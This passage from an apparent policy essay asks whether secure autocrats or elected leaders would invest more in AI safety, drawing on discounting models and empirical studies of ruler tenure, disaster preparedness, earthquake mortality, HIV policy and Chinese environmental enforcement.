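Suppose an elected leader is 50 and expects to live to 82, while a secure ruler is 72 and expects to live to 85. If AI kills everyone in ten years, the elected leader loses 22 years of life and the ruler loses three. If both have the same time preference, the elected leader has about seven times as much to lose, which more than offsets the ruler's 5.5-fold advantage in the table. Some evidence from outside AI also suggests that rulers' horizons shorten as they age.

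Age also affects how much risk a person should accept to get advanced AI sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only the interests of people alive today. If they have 40 years left on average, and successful AI would raise that to 1,400 by curing ageing and disease, launching it at once increases their life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%.

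The number depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, but the effect of age does not. If AI would add only 20 years to everyone's life, Bostrom's formula implies that a person with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 33%, and a person with 10 years left up to 67%. An elderly ruler who hopes that AI will keep him alive therefore has more reason to accept the risk than a younger politician.

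Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk while people wait and continue to die of other causes. Under this assumption, the best wait is longer when the discount rate is higher. The centuries of extra life are mostly far in the future, so an impatient person gives them little weight, while an early death from AI keeps nearly its full weight. This reverses the usual argument, because the less patient leader is now more cautious. The effect can reverse again if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, because an impatient person would then want it sooner.

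Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, takes seriously the possibility that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom's result depends on excluding future generations, who would gain from almost any delay that made their existence more likely. If they are excluded, the argument applies to safety investment that delays advanced AI, but it gives an old ruler no reason to refuse safety research that leaves the date unchanged.

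### If the actor bears only part of the loss

An actor with more at stake can also outspend a more patient one. In the previous section, a subject was worth at most $1.6 million in taxes to a revenue-maximising ruler, while voters value their own lives at about $10 million. If an elected leader acts on the voters' valuation, their stake in each life is at least 6.25 times the ruler's. The ruler's greater patience makes up for this only when the harm is more than about eleven years away, so the elected leader would spend more on saving lives from any catastrophe before about 2037, despite discounting at 22%.

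A company's stake is far smaller. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion that counts only its own destruction therefore counts about 0.03% of the loss. With a 10% discount rate, it gives a harm thirty years away about 37 times the weight that the elected leader does, but this is far too little to make up for its smaller stake. Its managers and shareholders would die too, and presumably care about that, but they have no commercial reason to count anyone else's life. In slides for a talk on the model, Jones asked how to make AI labs take account of the risks they impose on others, and suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

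Even a national government bears only part of a global loss. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones does not say who should pay. If one country pays for safety research, it also protects countries that pay nothing. If it slows its own AI development, countries that care more about quick economic gains may take greater risks and undo some of the benefit.

Chevalier uses asteroid defence to check what governments pay to prevent extinction. She assumes that American spending of at most $3 billion over ten years halved the risk of a devastating impact on the United States. That spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the value Jones uses for a harm ten years away. Her estimate counts only American lives, so indifference to foreigners cannot explain the low figure. Lack of public support doesn't explain it either, since only 9% of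 American adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence.

An elected leader who discounts at 22% would also give a harm ten years away about a tenth of its full value. The match proves little, because the 22% is only an illustration. Chevalier offers two other explanations. Voters may find very small probabilities hard to judge, or they may think extinction is less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. Her estimate is also rough, because it depends on a guess about how much the spending reduced the risk.

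### How extinction risk affects patience

*The Paradox of Doom* argues that recognising the danger of extinction can weaken the incentive to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner start from two yearly risks, a person's own risk of dying, m, and the risk that humanity goes extinct, M. A selfish person gives next year a weight of

(1 − m)(1 − M)

so the two risks cause the same kind of impatience. A person who cares equally about all descendants also counts births. If births exactly replace deaths, the weight becomes 1 − M. Children carry on after a parent dies, so the parent's own mortality no longer makes the future count for less. Nobody's children carry on after extinction, so that risk remains in the discount rate however much people care about their families.

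People who come to believe that extinction is more likely should therefore become more impatient and invest less in the future. Growiec and Prettner conclude that such people would also invest less in preventing extinction, which would make it still more likely. They make an exception only for measures that people believe will reduce the risk. Their paper is purely theoretical and presents no evidence that people who learn about extinction risk become less patient. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that ordinary discount rates may already reflect the fear of extinction, so adding it separately could count it twice.

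The exception seems to cover most AI safety investment, because nobody would pay for safety work they expected to fail. In Jones's model, the best level of spending nearly triples when the risk quadruples. That risk occurs only once, so people who survive it have no further reason to discount for it. Growiec and Prettner assume a risk that returns every year, so a society could pay to survive this year's danger and still die from the same risk the following year.

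Even a recurring risk discourages prevention only when it is already large. Suppose a safety measure permanently removes a small fixed fraction of the yearly risk M, and an actor with an effective discount rate of d values every future year equally apart from discounting. The gain from the measure is proportional to

M/(d + M)²

which rises with M until M equals d and then falls. More danger therefore strengthens the secure ruler's incentive until the yearly risk reaches 5%, which would mean a 40% chance of extinction within a decade. The company's incentive grows until the yearly risk is 10%, and the elected leader's until it is 22%. If the measure removed the whole risk, more danger would always make it more attractive.

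The most patient of the three actors therefore loses the most from extinction risk. If each expects a benefit of 1 every year while in post, the stream is worth 20 to the ruler, 10 to the company and about 4.5 to the elected leader. A yearly extinction risk of 1% cuts these values by 17%, 9% and 4%. For a ruler who counts his heirs' reigns as his own and so discounts at only 2%, it cuts the value by a third. Such a ruler has the strongest reason to prevent extinction, but he also has more reason than the others to give up on other long-term investments if he thinks prevention is hopeless.

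## Cross-country statistics on long-serving rulers and long-term investment

Olson argued that rulers who are unlikely to lose office are more patient. If so, they should treat their economies better than less secure rulers do. Economists and political scientists have tested this using several decades of records on property rights, economic growth and public services from most of the world's countries. No such records exist for AI safety, but it is similar in that the ruler makes a sacrifice now and benefits later, if he is still in power.

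### Tenure and property rights

Olson worked with Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996) on *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, which tested whether property is safer under secure rulers, as his argument about confiscation predicts. They used six indicators, with no data from before 1969. Two were risk ratings that firms sold to foreign investors, and a third was bankers' view of the risk that a government would default. The others were inflation, the black-market premium on foreign currency, and the share of a country's money that people kept in banks instead of in cash, which tends to be low where people don't trust contracts.

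The study compared up to 174 autocrats' reigns, adjusting for income per head and the date. Autocrats who ruled longer scored better on all six indicators, and three of these links were statistically significant. The sample left out most communist countries.

The table gives their predicted scores on one of the two investor ratings for a country with an income of $2,500 per person in 1980. The rating runs from 0 to 50 and combines the risk of expropriation, the risk of broken contracts, corruption, the quality of the bureaucracy and the rule of law.

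| Years in power | Autocrat | Ruling family or party | Democratic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 | 13.9 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 18.8 | 17.8 | 14.8 |
| 25 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 19.7 |

The autocrat's gain of 3.4 points on a 50-point scale is slightly larger than the difference associated with a fivefold gap in income among autocracies. A family or party that keeps power from one leader to the next gains 6 points, so a ruler who expects his own side to succeed him may well look beyond his own reign. A new democracy scores far below a new autocrat, takes about 25 years to catch up, and then pulls ahead. The same equations give about 23 points for a democracy that has lasted fifty years and about 21 for an autocrat who has ruled that long, though hardly any do.

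Some countries may be both stable and well run for reasons unrelated to their rulers, so Clague and colleagues also compared each country with itself as its rulers came and went. Five of the six indicators still improved significantly as an autocrat's tenure lengthened. But the investor rating rose by only 1.3 points between the second year and the twenty-fifth in this comparison, so more than half of the original difference probably came from differences between countries rather than the length of the reigns.

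In the same comparison for elected leaders, by contrast, only the bankers' credit rating improved significantly with years in office. This casts doubt on the previous section's assumption that an elected leader's 20% hazard sets the horizon of the whole state. In an established democracy, courts protect property whether the prime minister expects to last one year or ten. But no court protects a budget for AI safety research, so the prime minister's own horizon probably matters more for that budget than for property.

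Countries that switched between autocracy and democracy during the period had safer property under autocracy on three of the six indicators, and the other three showed no significant difference. Only 21 countries switched, and some of them, such as Chile and Turkey, had reform-minded autocrats who took over from struggling democracies. Clague and colleagues think new democracies also do worse because people do not yet trust them to last.

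### Foreign aid and hereditary rulers

AI safety requires a ruler to spend, while respecting property does not. Wright (2008), in *To Invest or Insure?*, studied a closer comparison, which is how dictators use foreign aid. He argued that dictators who expect to stay in power invest aid in public goods, while those who fear a challenge spend it on repression and buying off opponents, or save it for themselves in case they fall. In dictatorships across 71 developing countries from 1961 to 2001, he found that aid was associated with higher growth where dictators had long time horizons and lower growth where they had short ones.

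Kilby and Kline (2012), in a comment on *To Invest or Insure?*, reran the analysis and found that aid's benefit to growth under dictators with long horizons depended on two observations, both from Jordan. Without them, aid had no effect on growth under secure dictators, but it still reduced growth under insecure ones. A dictator's horizon therefore still matters, but only because insecure dictators do harm. The findings on property fit this reading, since they mainly record rulers refraining from theft. On this evidence, security stops a ruler from looting but doesn't clearly make him invest, which is a weak basis for expecting him to pay for AI safety.

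Hereditary rulers, whom Olson expected to plan further ahead, are a better test of long horizons. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017), in *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, classified countries' leaders from 1874 to 2004 by family history. Economic growth was higher under hereditary leaders, but only where institutions placed weak constraints on the leader. They found a similar pattern in policies that affect growth.

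Because this finding holds only where constraints are weak, it means that a hereditary autocrat does better than an autocrat without an heir, not that he does better than a government that courts and a legislature constrain. Hereditary autocrats are also rare, making up only 6.4% of the leaders in the sample under the core definition in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025).

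### Rulers who do well last longer

Long tenure and good policy could be correlated even if no ruler thought about the future. Suppose half of all new dictators are competent. They run the economy well and have a 5% chance of losing power each year, while the others have a 20% chance. After twenty years, about 36% of the competent dictators are still in power but only 1% of the others, so nearly every veteran is competent. Anyone who compared veterans with newcomers would find that the veterans governed better, and might wrongly attribute this to their long time horizons.

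The main flaw in studies of tenure is that a long reign may be the result of good policy rather than its cause. Earlier research found that coups are less likely when the economy is growing. Studies of hereditary rule have the same problem. *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* links the end of a ruling line to poor growth under its last leader, so the families that remain in the data for several generations are disproportionately the ones that had good growth.

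Clague and colleagues tried several ways to address this problem, including adding the eventual length of each reign to their equations. If competence explains both long reigns and good policy, years served so far should add nothing once eventual length is included. But years served were still associated with better scores on five of the six indicators, and the association was statistically significant for three. This is their best evidence that something changes as a reign goes on.

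Their other checks are less convincing. If good policy prolongs reigns, a ruler's tenure next year should predict this year's property rights better than his tenure last year. They found no clear difference, but the two tenure figures differ by two years unless the ruler changes, so the test could hardly have detected one. They also tried predicting tenure from the ruler's age when he took power and the length of his predecessor's reign. The results were mixed and very imprecise, and the estimate for money in banks changed sign.

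They also argue that the bias could run the other way. An insecure dictator who loots the country can pay his soldiers with the money, and may therefore stay in power for decades. Treating his long reign as a sign of security would make security look worse for property than it is. This seems plausible for some dictators, but nobody knows how many.

### When rulers die in office

A cleaner method is to study rulers who leave office for reasons unconnected with the economy. Jones and Olken (2003), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used deaths in office. (Benjamin Jones is not the Jones who modelled spending on AI risk.) Their draft, later published in 2005, covers 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, since an economic crisis might provoke one, and kept deaths from illness or accident. For 57 of these, they had enough data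 to compare economic growth before and after the death.

Economic growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not after those of elected leaders. When highly autocratic leaders died, annual growth rose by an average of 3 percentage points. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year during the eleven-year rule of Samora Machel, who nationalised all land and fought a guerrilla insurgency. After he died in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets and sought peace, and growth averaged 2.4% a year. In Taiwan, growth did not visibly change when Chiang Kai-shek died in 1975 and power passed to his son.

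The deaths show that individual autocrats affect growth, which must be true for their personal horizons to matter. No effect appears in democracies, which is consistent with the finding that an elected leader's tenure makes little difference to property. It is harder to draw conclusions about horizons themselves, because a successor may be more competent than the dead ruler, hold different beliefs, be younger or be less secure, and any of these could change growth.

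Even so, the rise in growth is some evidence against the view that long tenure makes rulers patient. Autocrats are least secure when they are new. Clague and colleagues calculated that between 1948 and 1982, an autocrat faced a 32% chance of a coup attempt in his first year and 20% in his second, compared with less than 10% in most years after the sixth. If security from coups mattered most, growth should usually fall when a long-serving autocrat dies and a newcomer replaces him.

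One defence of the theory is that part of the improvement may have come from weaker autocracy and not from a better autocrat. Jones and Olken found that countries tended to become more democratic after an autocrat's death, and that small steps towards democracy seemed to increase growth, while dramatic ones reduced it. But they also found that autocrats affected growth through government spending and monetary policy, with no sign of an effect through private investment, where Olson's argument about confiscation would predict a large one.

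### Years served and years left

The leaders who died in office were on average eight years older than other leaders. Many of them had ruled for a long time and had few years left, which may explain why growth improved after they died. Only the years a ruler still expects to have in power can affect his choices about the future. The years he has already served are at best a rough guide to how many he expects, and they become misleading as he ages.

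Clague and colleagues measured a ruler's time horizon by years served because a ruler who has survived the first few years is much less likely to face a coup. They decided against adjusting for age because even at 80 an American man could expect more than five further years of life, and a ruler can do far more to prevent a coup than to prevent his own death.

Five or six years is a short horizon, though. If a ruler of 80 has six years left on average, his yearly risk of dying is about 17%. With a time preference of 2% as well, he gives a harm ten years away a weight of only 0.15, even if nobody can remove him. In the previous section, the elected leader gave it 0.11 and the secure ruler 0.61. By his eighties, a secure ruler without an heir he cares about has lost almost all of his advantage over the elected leader.

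Statistics on growth support this. *No Country for Old Men* (Jong-A-Pin and Mierau 2011; journal version 2022) models a dictator who spreads his country's resources over the rest of his reign. In the model, the economy grows more slowly when he has fewer years left because he is more likely to die or lose power. Jong-A-Pin and Mierau tested this on dictators in 116 countries, allowing for lasting differences between countries and between dictators, and for differences between years. They found that growth fell as dictators aged. Illness or losing touch with the country could also explain why growth falls under older dictators. The result held after accounting for tenure, so losing touch over a long reign is not the whole explanation, but illness could still be part of it.

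Félix Houphouët-Boigny ruled Côte d'Ivoire from 1960 until he died in 1993. By then the economy had shrunk for 14 years in a row, by an average of 3% a year. During those years he spent $300 million building the world's largest Catholic basilica in his home town as his burial place. Jones and Olken, who describe the case, do not blame him for all of the decline, because cocoa and coffee prices collapsed in the early 1980s. But any study that measures a ruler's time horizon by years served would have given him one of the longest in Africa, even while he was preparing for his death.

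Age can also make a ruler safer from revolt. Magni Berton and Panel (2014), in *Elderhood and compliance*, studied 149 countries from 1946 to 2001 and found that civil wars were less likely to break out under older dictators. They argue that opponents who expect the ruler to die soon would rather wait than fight. The pattern appeared only in dictatorships that had no party, army or royal family to arrange the succession, and not in democracies.

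In these dictatorships, a ruler can be safe from removal and still have a short time horizon. An old ruler may be safe because everyone expects his rule to be short. A measure based on coups or revolts would count him as very secure, yet he has little reason to invest in anything that pays off in fifteen years.

In September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, talking about organ transplants and the possibility of people living to 150 this century. However long he has already ruled, a 72-year-old has 13 years to plan for if he expects to live to 85, or 78 years if he expects to live to 150.

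### The Lee thesis and the spread of growth rates

Most of these studies compare autocrats with one another. The case for autocracy over democracy depends on a stronger claim, that an autocrat can make decisions that are unpopular now but bring benefits much later, because he doesn't have to win the next election. The economist Amartya Sen called this the Lee thesis, after Lee Kuan Yew, who ruled Singapore for decades. Accepting slower AI development for the sake of safety would be a good example of such a decision.

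Millemaci and colleagues compared 291 decades of stable democracy with 450 of stable autocracy, each in a single country, between 1960 and 2019. Growth averaged 2.4% a year in the democracies and 1.4% in the autocracies, and some autocracies may have exaggerated their figures. Growth also varied far more among the autocracies, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points against 1.8. Their average annual growth ranged from −13.3% in the worst decade to 13.3% in the best. Supporters of the thesis usually point to countries such as Singapore, South Korea and China, which grew very fast under autocratic rule. Millemaci and colleagues reply that so many autocracies have failed that anyone can find cases for either side.

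Researchers call this wide spread the autocratic gamble. One explanation is that only some autocrats care about their people's long-term welfare. Another is that all autocrats are self-interested, and growth serves the interests of some of them. Millemaci and colleagues reasoned that a ruler who cared about his people would also improve their health and schooling, whereas a selfish one might pursue only growth.

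They therefore built a measure of what they call long-term benevolence from six expert ratings by the Varieties of Democracy project. Three ratings cover whether spending goes to public goods or to favoured groups, and how equally people can get good basic education and health care. The other three cover whether leaders give public reasons for important decisions, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments. The researchers combined the six into the weighted sum that captures as much of their shared variation as possible. This sum accounts for two-thirds of the ratings' total variation and gives them nearly equal weight. In the 2010s, Norway scored highest at 4.5 and Syria lowest at −3.9.

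Democracies scored higher in every decade, and the gap was always more than 0.85 standard deviations after adjusting for religion, legal tradition, geography and population density. In the 2010s it was about as large as the difference between Norway and Australia. When a statistical procedure chose which of these factors to include, the gap was smaller, at 0.74 in the 1990s and 0.81 in the 2000s. The gap was much wider in the 1960s than it has been since 1990.

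None of these adjustments accounts for income, so some of the gap may reflect the better services of rich countries. As a rough check on individual ratings, we can leave out high-income countries. This reduces the gap between democracies and autocracies by about 30% for health care and 40% for education, but only 10% for respecting counterarguments. Wealth therefore explains part of the difference in services, but less than half. The rating for counterarguments also overlaps with the definition of democracy, since respect for opponents is close to what people mean by the word. The researchers avoided any rating that the project used to classify regimes, and most of their results hold with a shorter list of ratings, but the overlap is hard to remove completely.

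The measure may also capture patience only partly. A one-point rise in a country's score tends to precede an increase in public investment of about half a percent of GDP over the next five years. This is some evidence of patience, but the result is weaker under a more demanding method. Health and education pay off slowly, but a government may provide them because voters want them now. The measure also mixes patience with a ruler's stake in the public's welfare. A ruler who plans forty years ahead but cares only about his own revenue would score badly, as would a kind ruler who never thinks beyond next year.

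The study therefore doesn't refute Olson, because he never claimed that secure rulers were kind and because it compares whole regimes without separating secure autocrats from insecure ones. It is much stronger evidence against the Lee thesis. For any given score, a larger share of democracies than of autocracies reaches it, so there is no group of exceptionally far-sighted autocracies at the top. Singapore, in twentieth place, was the only autocracy among the twenty highest scores for the 2010s. Millemaci and colleagues conclude that fast growth under autocrats probably comes from self-interest.

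A ruler's willingness to invest in AI safety then depends a lot on whether he sees it as protection for himself or as a service to his subjects. Autocrats have sometimes been very good at investing in their own protection, but seldom at investing in services for their subjects. Preventing human extinction protects the ruler too. But if he expects to survive a catastrophe in a bunker, he will see prevention as more like a service to his subjects, such as rural health care.

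The wide variation in growth rates among autocracies is a further problem. When a ruler ruins his country's economy, most of the damage stays inside its borders, and strong growth elsewhere can offset it in the world average. But an AI catastrophe could spread to every country, and one careful government could not make up for a reckless one. So even if autocrats were as careful as elected governments on average, the world would be less safe if their care varied as widely as their growth rates do.

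## Studies of how governments prevent disasters, epidemics and pollution

A flood barrier costs money immediately, but the reduction in flood damage may come thirty years later, under another government. AI safety is much more like a flood barrier than a port or a canal, so growth rates are only indirect evidence of how well a government would invest in it. A ruler who built ports well but neglected every flood barrier would still have good growth figures until a flood came.

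Studies of earthquakes, storms, epidemics and pollution examine decisions more like the one governments face over AI. Most look at what voters reward or what kind of regime a country has, and only a few deal directly with how long leaders expect to stay in power.

### Why governments cut what voters cannot see

*Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia* (Bonfiglioli and Gancia, 2013) models a politician who wants to stay in office and whose ability nobody knows at first, including the politician. Voters see how well the country is doing but not how hard the government works or how much it invests in the future, so they cannot tell whether good results come from ability or from money that should have gone into prevention.

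Suppose voters expect every government to spend 5 units of its budget on prevention, and judge it by what it achieves with the rest. A government that quietly spends only 2 has 3 more for things voters notice, so it looks more capable than it is. But every government can do this, so voters come to expect it and subtract 3 from the results they see, which removes the advantage. A government that went back to spending 5 would then look 3 units worse than average, and voters would mistake it for an incompetent one. Governments therefore keep spending too little on prevention, even though voters know they are doing it.

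This would explain a puzzling pattern in the research that Bonfiglioli and Gancia review. Strong growth raises a government's chance of re-election, but loose budgets do not, and voters sometimes punish them. In this model, governments adopt such short-sighted policies anyway because they fear looking worse than their predecessors.

Governments are most tempted to make hidden cuts when visible results are a good guide to ability. Suppose ability and luck together make visible results vary with a standard deviation of 2 units. An unexpected hidden cut of 1 unit then raises an average government's chance of re-election from 50% to about 69%. If the standard deviation is 10, the same cut raises it only to about 54%, a gain hardly worth the damage. Governments should therefore be less short-sighted in turbulent times. Bonfiglioli and Gancia found some support for this in 20 rich countries between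 1975 and 2000, where deficits tended to shrink after volatile years. Economic disruption from AI might make governments less short-sighted in the same way, but it would also make it harder for voters to recognise and remove a bad government.

Electoral myopia and the risk of losing office are different problems and can have opposite effects. A president in her last permitted term is certain to leave, so she has a short horizon under the formula for the effective discount rate. But she has no election to win and no reason to hide cuts from voters. In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, myopia depends on how much a leader can change the chance of re-election, and leaders who are certain to win or lose cannot change it at all. A one-term limit therefore encourages investment in the model. It also makes politicians work less hard and stops voters from keeping the good ones, so it is worthwhile only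 if office is very rewarding and long-term policy matters more than effort and selection.

A secure ruler also avoids this temptation, because he doesn't need to look capable in the short term. This is a better reason to expect prevention from him than his patience, since an elected leader may be just as patient.

### American voters and disaster spending

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters reward relief spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness spending beforehand, such as flood control. They matched federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and compared each county with itself over time.

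Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 a person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Healy and Malhotra calculated that 1% more relief nationwide, or about $122 million over four years, would gain the party some 4,500 votes, at roughly $27,000 each. They found no such gain from preparedness spending. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and the margin of error makes a gain even a sixth as large as that from relief unlikely.

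Presidents spent accordingly, with $5.00 a person in federal money going to relief and $1.41 to preparedness in the three years before the 1988 election. Before the 2004 election, the figures were $68.18 for relief and $0.53 for preparedness, excluding a large programme of grants to firefighters that mostly concerned terrorism. Counties that had voted for the president's party received more relief than others with similar damage, but past votes made no difference to preparedness spending.

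Preparedness spending was nevertheless a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising it by 1% over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so the increase cost $6.7 million and saved $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent, in that cycle alone. Including later cycles, and assuming 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation, they estimated that each dollar saved about $15 in total.

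Given the margin of error on the 0.105%, the figure could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 in the first cycle. It is also an average, and governments probably pay for the most urgent projects first, so an additional dollar would save less.

Impatience cannot explain why presidents passed up such a return. If we raise the 4% interest rate in Healy and Malhotra's method to 22%, the elected leader's rate in the earlier calculations, a dollar of preparedness still saves about $4. Even a leader that impatient would buy more preparedness if the damage fell on him, or if voters gave him credit for avoiding it. A longer horizon would therefore not have solved the problem, because the president's political stake in future damage was too small.

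Of the explanations Healy and Malhotra tried for the voters' behaviour, the best supported is that voters like to receive money themselves. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, while public assistance such as clearing debris won none. Forgetting alone does not explain the behaviour, because relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over three years. Voters were probably not confused about which president deserved the credit, because projects that began and finished within one term also won no votes, and larger projects did no better than small ones.

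Government spending on AI safety is about as unlike a direct payment to individuals as spending can be. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so it is hard to tell whether voters would reward prevention spending if it were paid to them directly.

Prevention may win votes if people can see it. After the attacks of September 11, the American government spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger notices. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency ran Project Impact, which gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to them in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since those counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact on the day of an earthquake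 near Seattle, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

An elected government that wanted credit for AI safety would presumably choose measures that voters notice, even if other measures would be more useful. Guards outside a data centre are more visible to voters than researchers studying how a model reaches its decisions.

### Distrust of long-term promises

The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews ran survey experiments on why Americans support a policy less when its benefits arrive later. In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), they concluded that much of the reason was distrust that the promised benefits would ever come, rather than unwillingness to wait for them.

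Distrust of future governments leads voters to give future benefits less weight, just as the risk of losing office does for politicians. Suppose a voter has a time preference of 2% a year and thinks there is an 8% chance each year that a later government will cancel a programme or spend its money on something else. The voter's effective discount rate is 10%, so a benefit ten years away has a weight of 0.37 instead of 0.82. This voter would look impatient in an opinion poll. But a parliament could win the voter's support by making the programme hard to cancel, which would not persuade someone who really was impatient.

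Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in *Political Behavior* that compared how living through a disaster and knowing about disaster policy affect people's views on preparedness. The study found that people opposed preparedness more because they were uninformed or misinformed than because they hadn't experienced a disaster. This is mildly encouraging for AI safety, since nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe but people can learn about the risk.

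A secure ruler does not have to persuade voters, but he does have to persuade others, such as AI researchers and foreign governments, who may have to rely on his word that he will keep to a safety policy. He is likely to still be in power in ten years, but as Olson pointed out, no court can force him to keep his word.

### Terms of office assigned by lot

The main difficulty in studying long-serving rulers is that good policy may itself keep them in power. Argentina's congress offers a way around this problem because it assigned terms by lot, once in each chamber. After democracy returned in 1983, members of the lower house drew terms of two or four years. Senators later drew terms of two, four or six years. *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, covers 254 members of the lower house and 71 senators. Legislators with long terms were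 on average no more able or hard-working than their colleagues when they started, so any later difference should come from the length of the term.

Dal Bó and Rossi (2011), in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, found that longer terms increased effort, both on separate measures of legislative work and on an index that combined them. They favour the explanation that longer terms give politicians more time to benefit from their effort. A member who spends a year learning how the tax system works can use that knowledge for three more years of a four-year term, but for only one more year of a two-year term. The evidence did not support the alternative explanation that short terms reduce effort because campaigning takes up time.

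This is the cleanest evidence that a longer horizon changes what politicians do, and it supports the part of Olson's argument that could not be settled with cross-country data. It is far from enough to establish his conclusion. The legislators' terms differed by a few years, not decades, and they all had to answer to parties and voters. Their work was also fairly visible. A legislator who drafts more bills gets noticed, but one who spends the same time preventing a disaster may get nothing in return, however long the term.

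Lengthening terms is hard in practice. Titiunik (2016) reports that legislators in at least 26 American states had introduced bills to do so since 2000, without success.

### Earthquake deaths and ruling parties

A government that enforces strict building rules can prevent most earthquake deaths. The rules make every new building more expensive, and the benefit comes at an unknown date. Plümper and Neumayer (2011), in *Earthquake Mortality and Damage*, note that a government may put off such rules even when it knows they are in the public interest, because owners who would not choose a stronger building themselves dislike having to pay for one.

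In *Earthquake propensity and the politics of mortality prevention*, Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper (2011) asked why some governments act to prevent earthquake deaths. They counted deaths in years when a country had an earthquake of at least magnitude 5, adjusting for the earthquake's strength and depth and the country's income and population. They then compared countries where strong earthquakes are common with countries where they are rare.

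An earthquake of a given strength killed fewer people where strong earthquakes were common. Governments there have more to gain from building regulations, and voters are less tolerant of a government that neglects those regulations. Plümper and Neumayer contrast Japan, where most buildings can withstand a strong earthquake, with Spain, where few policymakers had considered the danger. In 2011, an earthquake of only magnitude 5.1 killed nine people in the Spanish city of Lorca, though it was unusually shallow.

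In the working-paper version of the study, which covers 1960 to 2005, older democracies responded more strongly to the danger than younger ones. Among autocracies, those with highly institutionalised ruling parties did better than the rest. Such parties have their own rules and organisation and can outlast their leaders. Corrupt governments did worse, and Plümper and Neumayer suggest this is partly because builders can bribe inspectors to ignore building rules.

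These results agree with Olson that long horizons matter, but the horizons that matter seem to be those of organisations. A government that depends on one man's survival therefore seems unlikely to invest patiently in prevention. The study gives no reason to expect fewer earthquake deaths under a dictator with no real party, even if he is secure in power for thirty years. The evidence on property rights pointed the same way, since a ruling party or family gained more from long tenure than a single autocrat did.

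Plümper and Neumayer also expect democracies to respond more than autocracies, and report that their data support this. They argue that an autocrat needs the support of a small, rich elite, whose houses usually withstand earthquakes and whose losses he can cover with private payments. He can let other people's houses collapse without losing the supporters he needs. The same reasoning would apply to an AI catastrophe that the elite expected to survive, such as an engineered pandemic that largely spared people with private doctors and remote houses.

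### AIDS and the beliefs of leaders

AIDS ought to be a good test of time horizons. A person can carry HIV for about ten years before falling ill, so most of the deaths prevented by a campaign this year would have happened about a decade later. A leader who expects to be out of office by then has little to gain from the campaign.

The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because researchers have measured commitment badly. *Conceptual and methodological challenges to measuring political commitment to respond to HIV* (Fox, Goldberg and colleagues, 2011) found that many studies counted a government as committed if its country's infection rate fell, so they cannot show whether commitment reduces infections. Infections fell in Zimbabwe, Kenya and Haiti, although none of these countries was known for strong government action on prevention.

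Fox and colleagues propose studying separately what leaders say, what institutions they set up and what they spend. The distinction would be just as useful for AI safety, where leaders give up almost nothing by making a speech about the dangers. They also draw on research that separates leaders who believe in a policy from those who adopt it under pressure, because the two groups tend to carry it out differently even when it has the same name.

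Uganda and Thailand are the early cases in which falling HIV infections plausibly followed from government policy. President Yoweri Museveni of Uganda, who took power in 1986 and went on to rule for decades, won praise for speaking openly about the disease. He fits Olson's theory, but Thailand doesn't, because it changed prime ministers repeatedly during its campaign in the early 1990s.

South Africa is the more instructive case for AI. Thabo Mbeki's party held about two-thirds of the seats in parliament, so he had little reason to fear the next election. He equivocated about the science of HIV, which researchers have treated as a sign of weak commitment. A longer term would not have helped, because he doubted the explanation of the disease that prevention relied on. A secure ruler who thinks AI risk is a fantasy would be in the same position, and his security would make him harder to correct.

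Elected governments have sometimes made up for short tenure by creating institutions that their successors find hard to abolish. Brazil set up a national AIDS commission early and committed to providing treatment. In the United States, the Ryan White legislation created programmes and expectations that later governments could not easily reverse. If an elected leader can bind the next three leaders, the first leader's chance of losing office is a fairly weak predictor of how long the policy will last. Binding successors also addresses the distrust that Jacobs and Matthews found. But institutions bind successors to bad policies as well as good ones, which is a serious drawback for AI, where the right policy may change within a year or two.

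### Pollution and the rotation of local officials

China's leaders have often set long-term environmental goals, and some observers have hoped that a one-party state would pursue them more steadily than a democracy. *Authoritarian Environmentalism Undermined?* (Eaton and Kostka, 2014) used fieldwork from 2010 to 2012 to examine how local governments handled these goals. Local party secretaries and mayors moved to a new post every three or four years, so they tended to meet environmental targets in quick, low-quality ways rather than do slower work that would have produced a cleaner economy under their successors.

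An official who changes posts every three and a half years has a yearly hazard of leaving of about 29%. With a time preference of 2% added, the official gives a benefit ten years away a weight of about 0.05, less than half the weight given by the elected leader in the earlier calculations. So the officials who carry out a patient regime's policy can easily be less patient than an elected politician.

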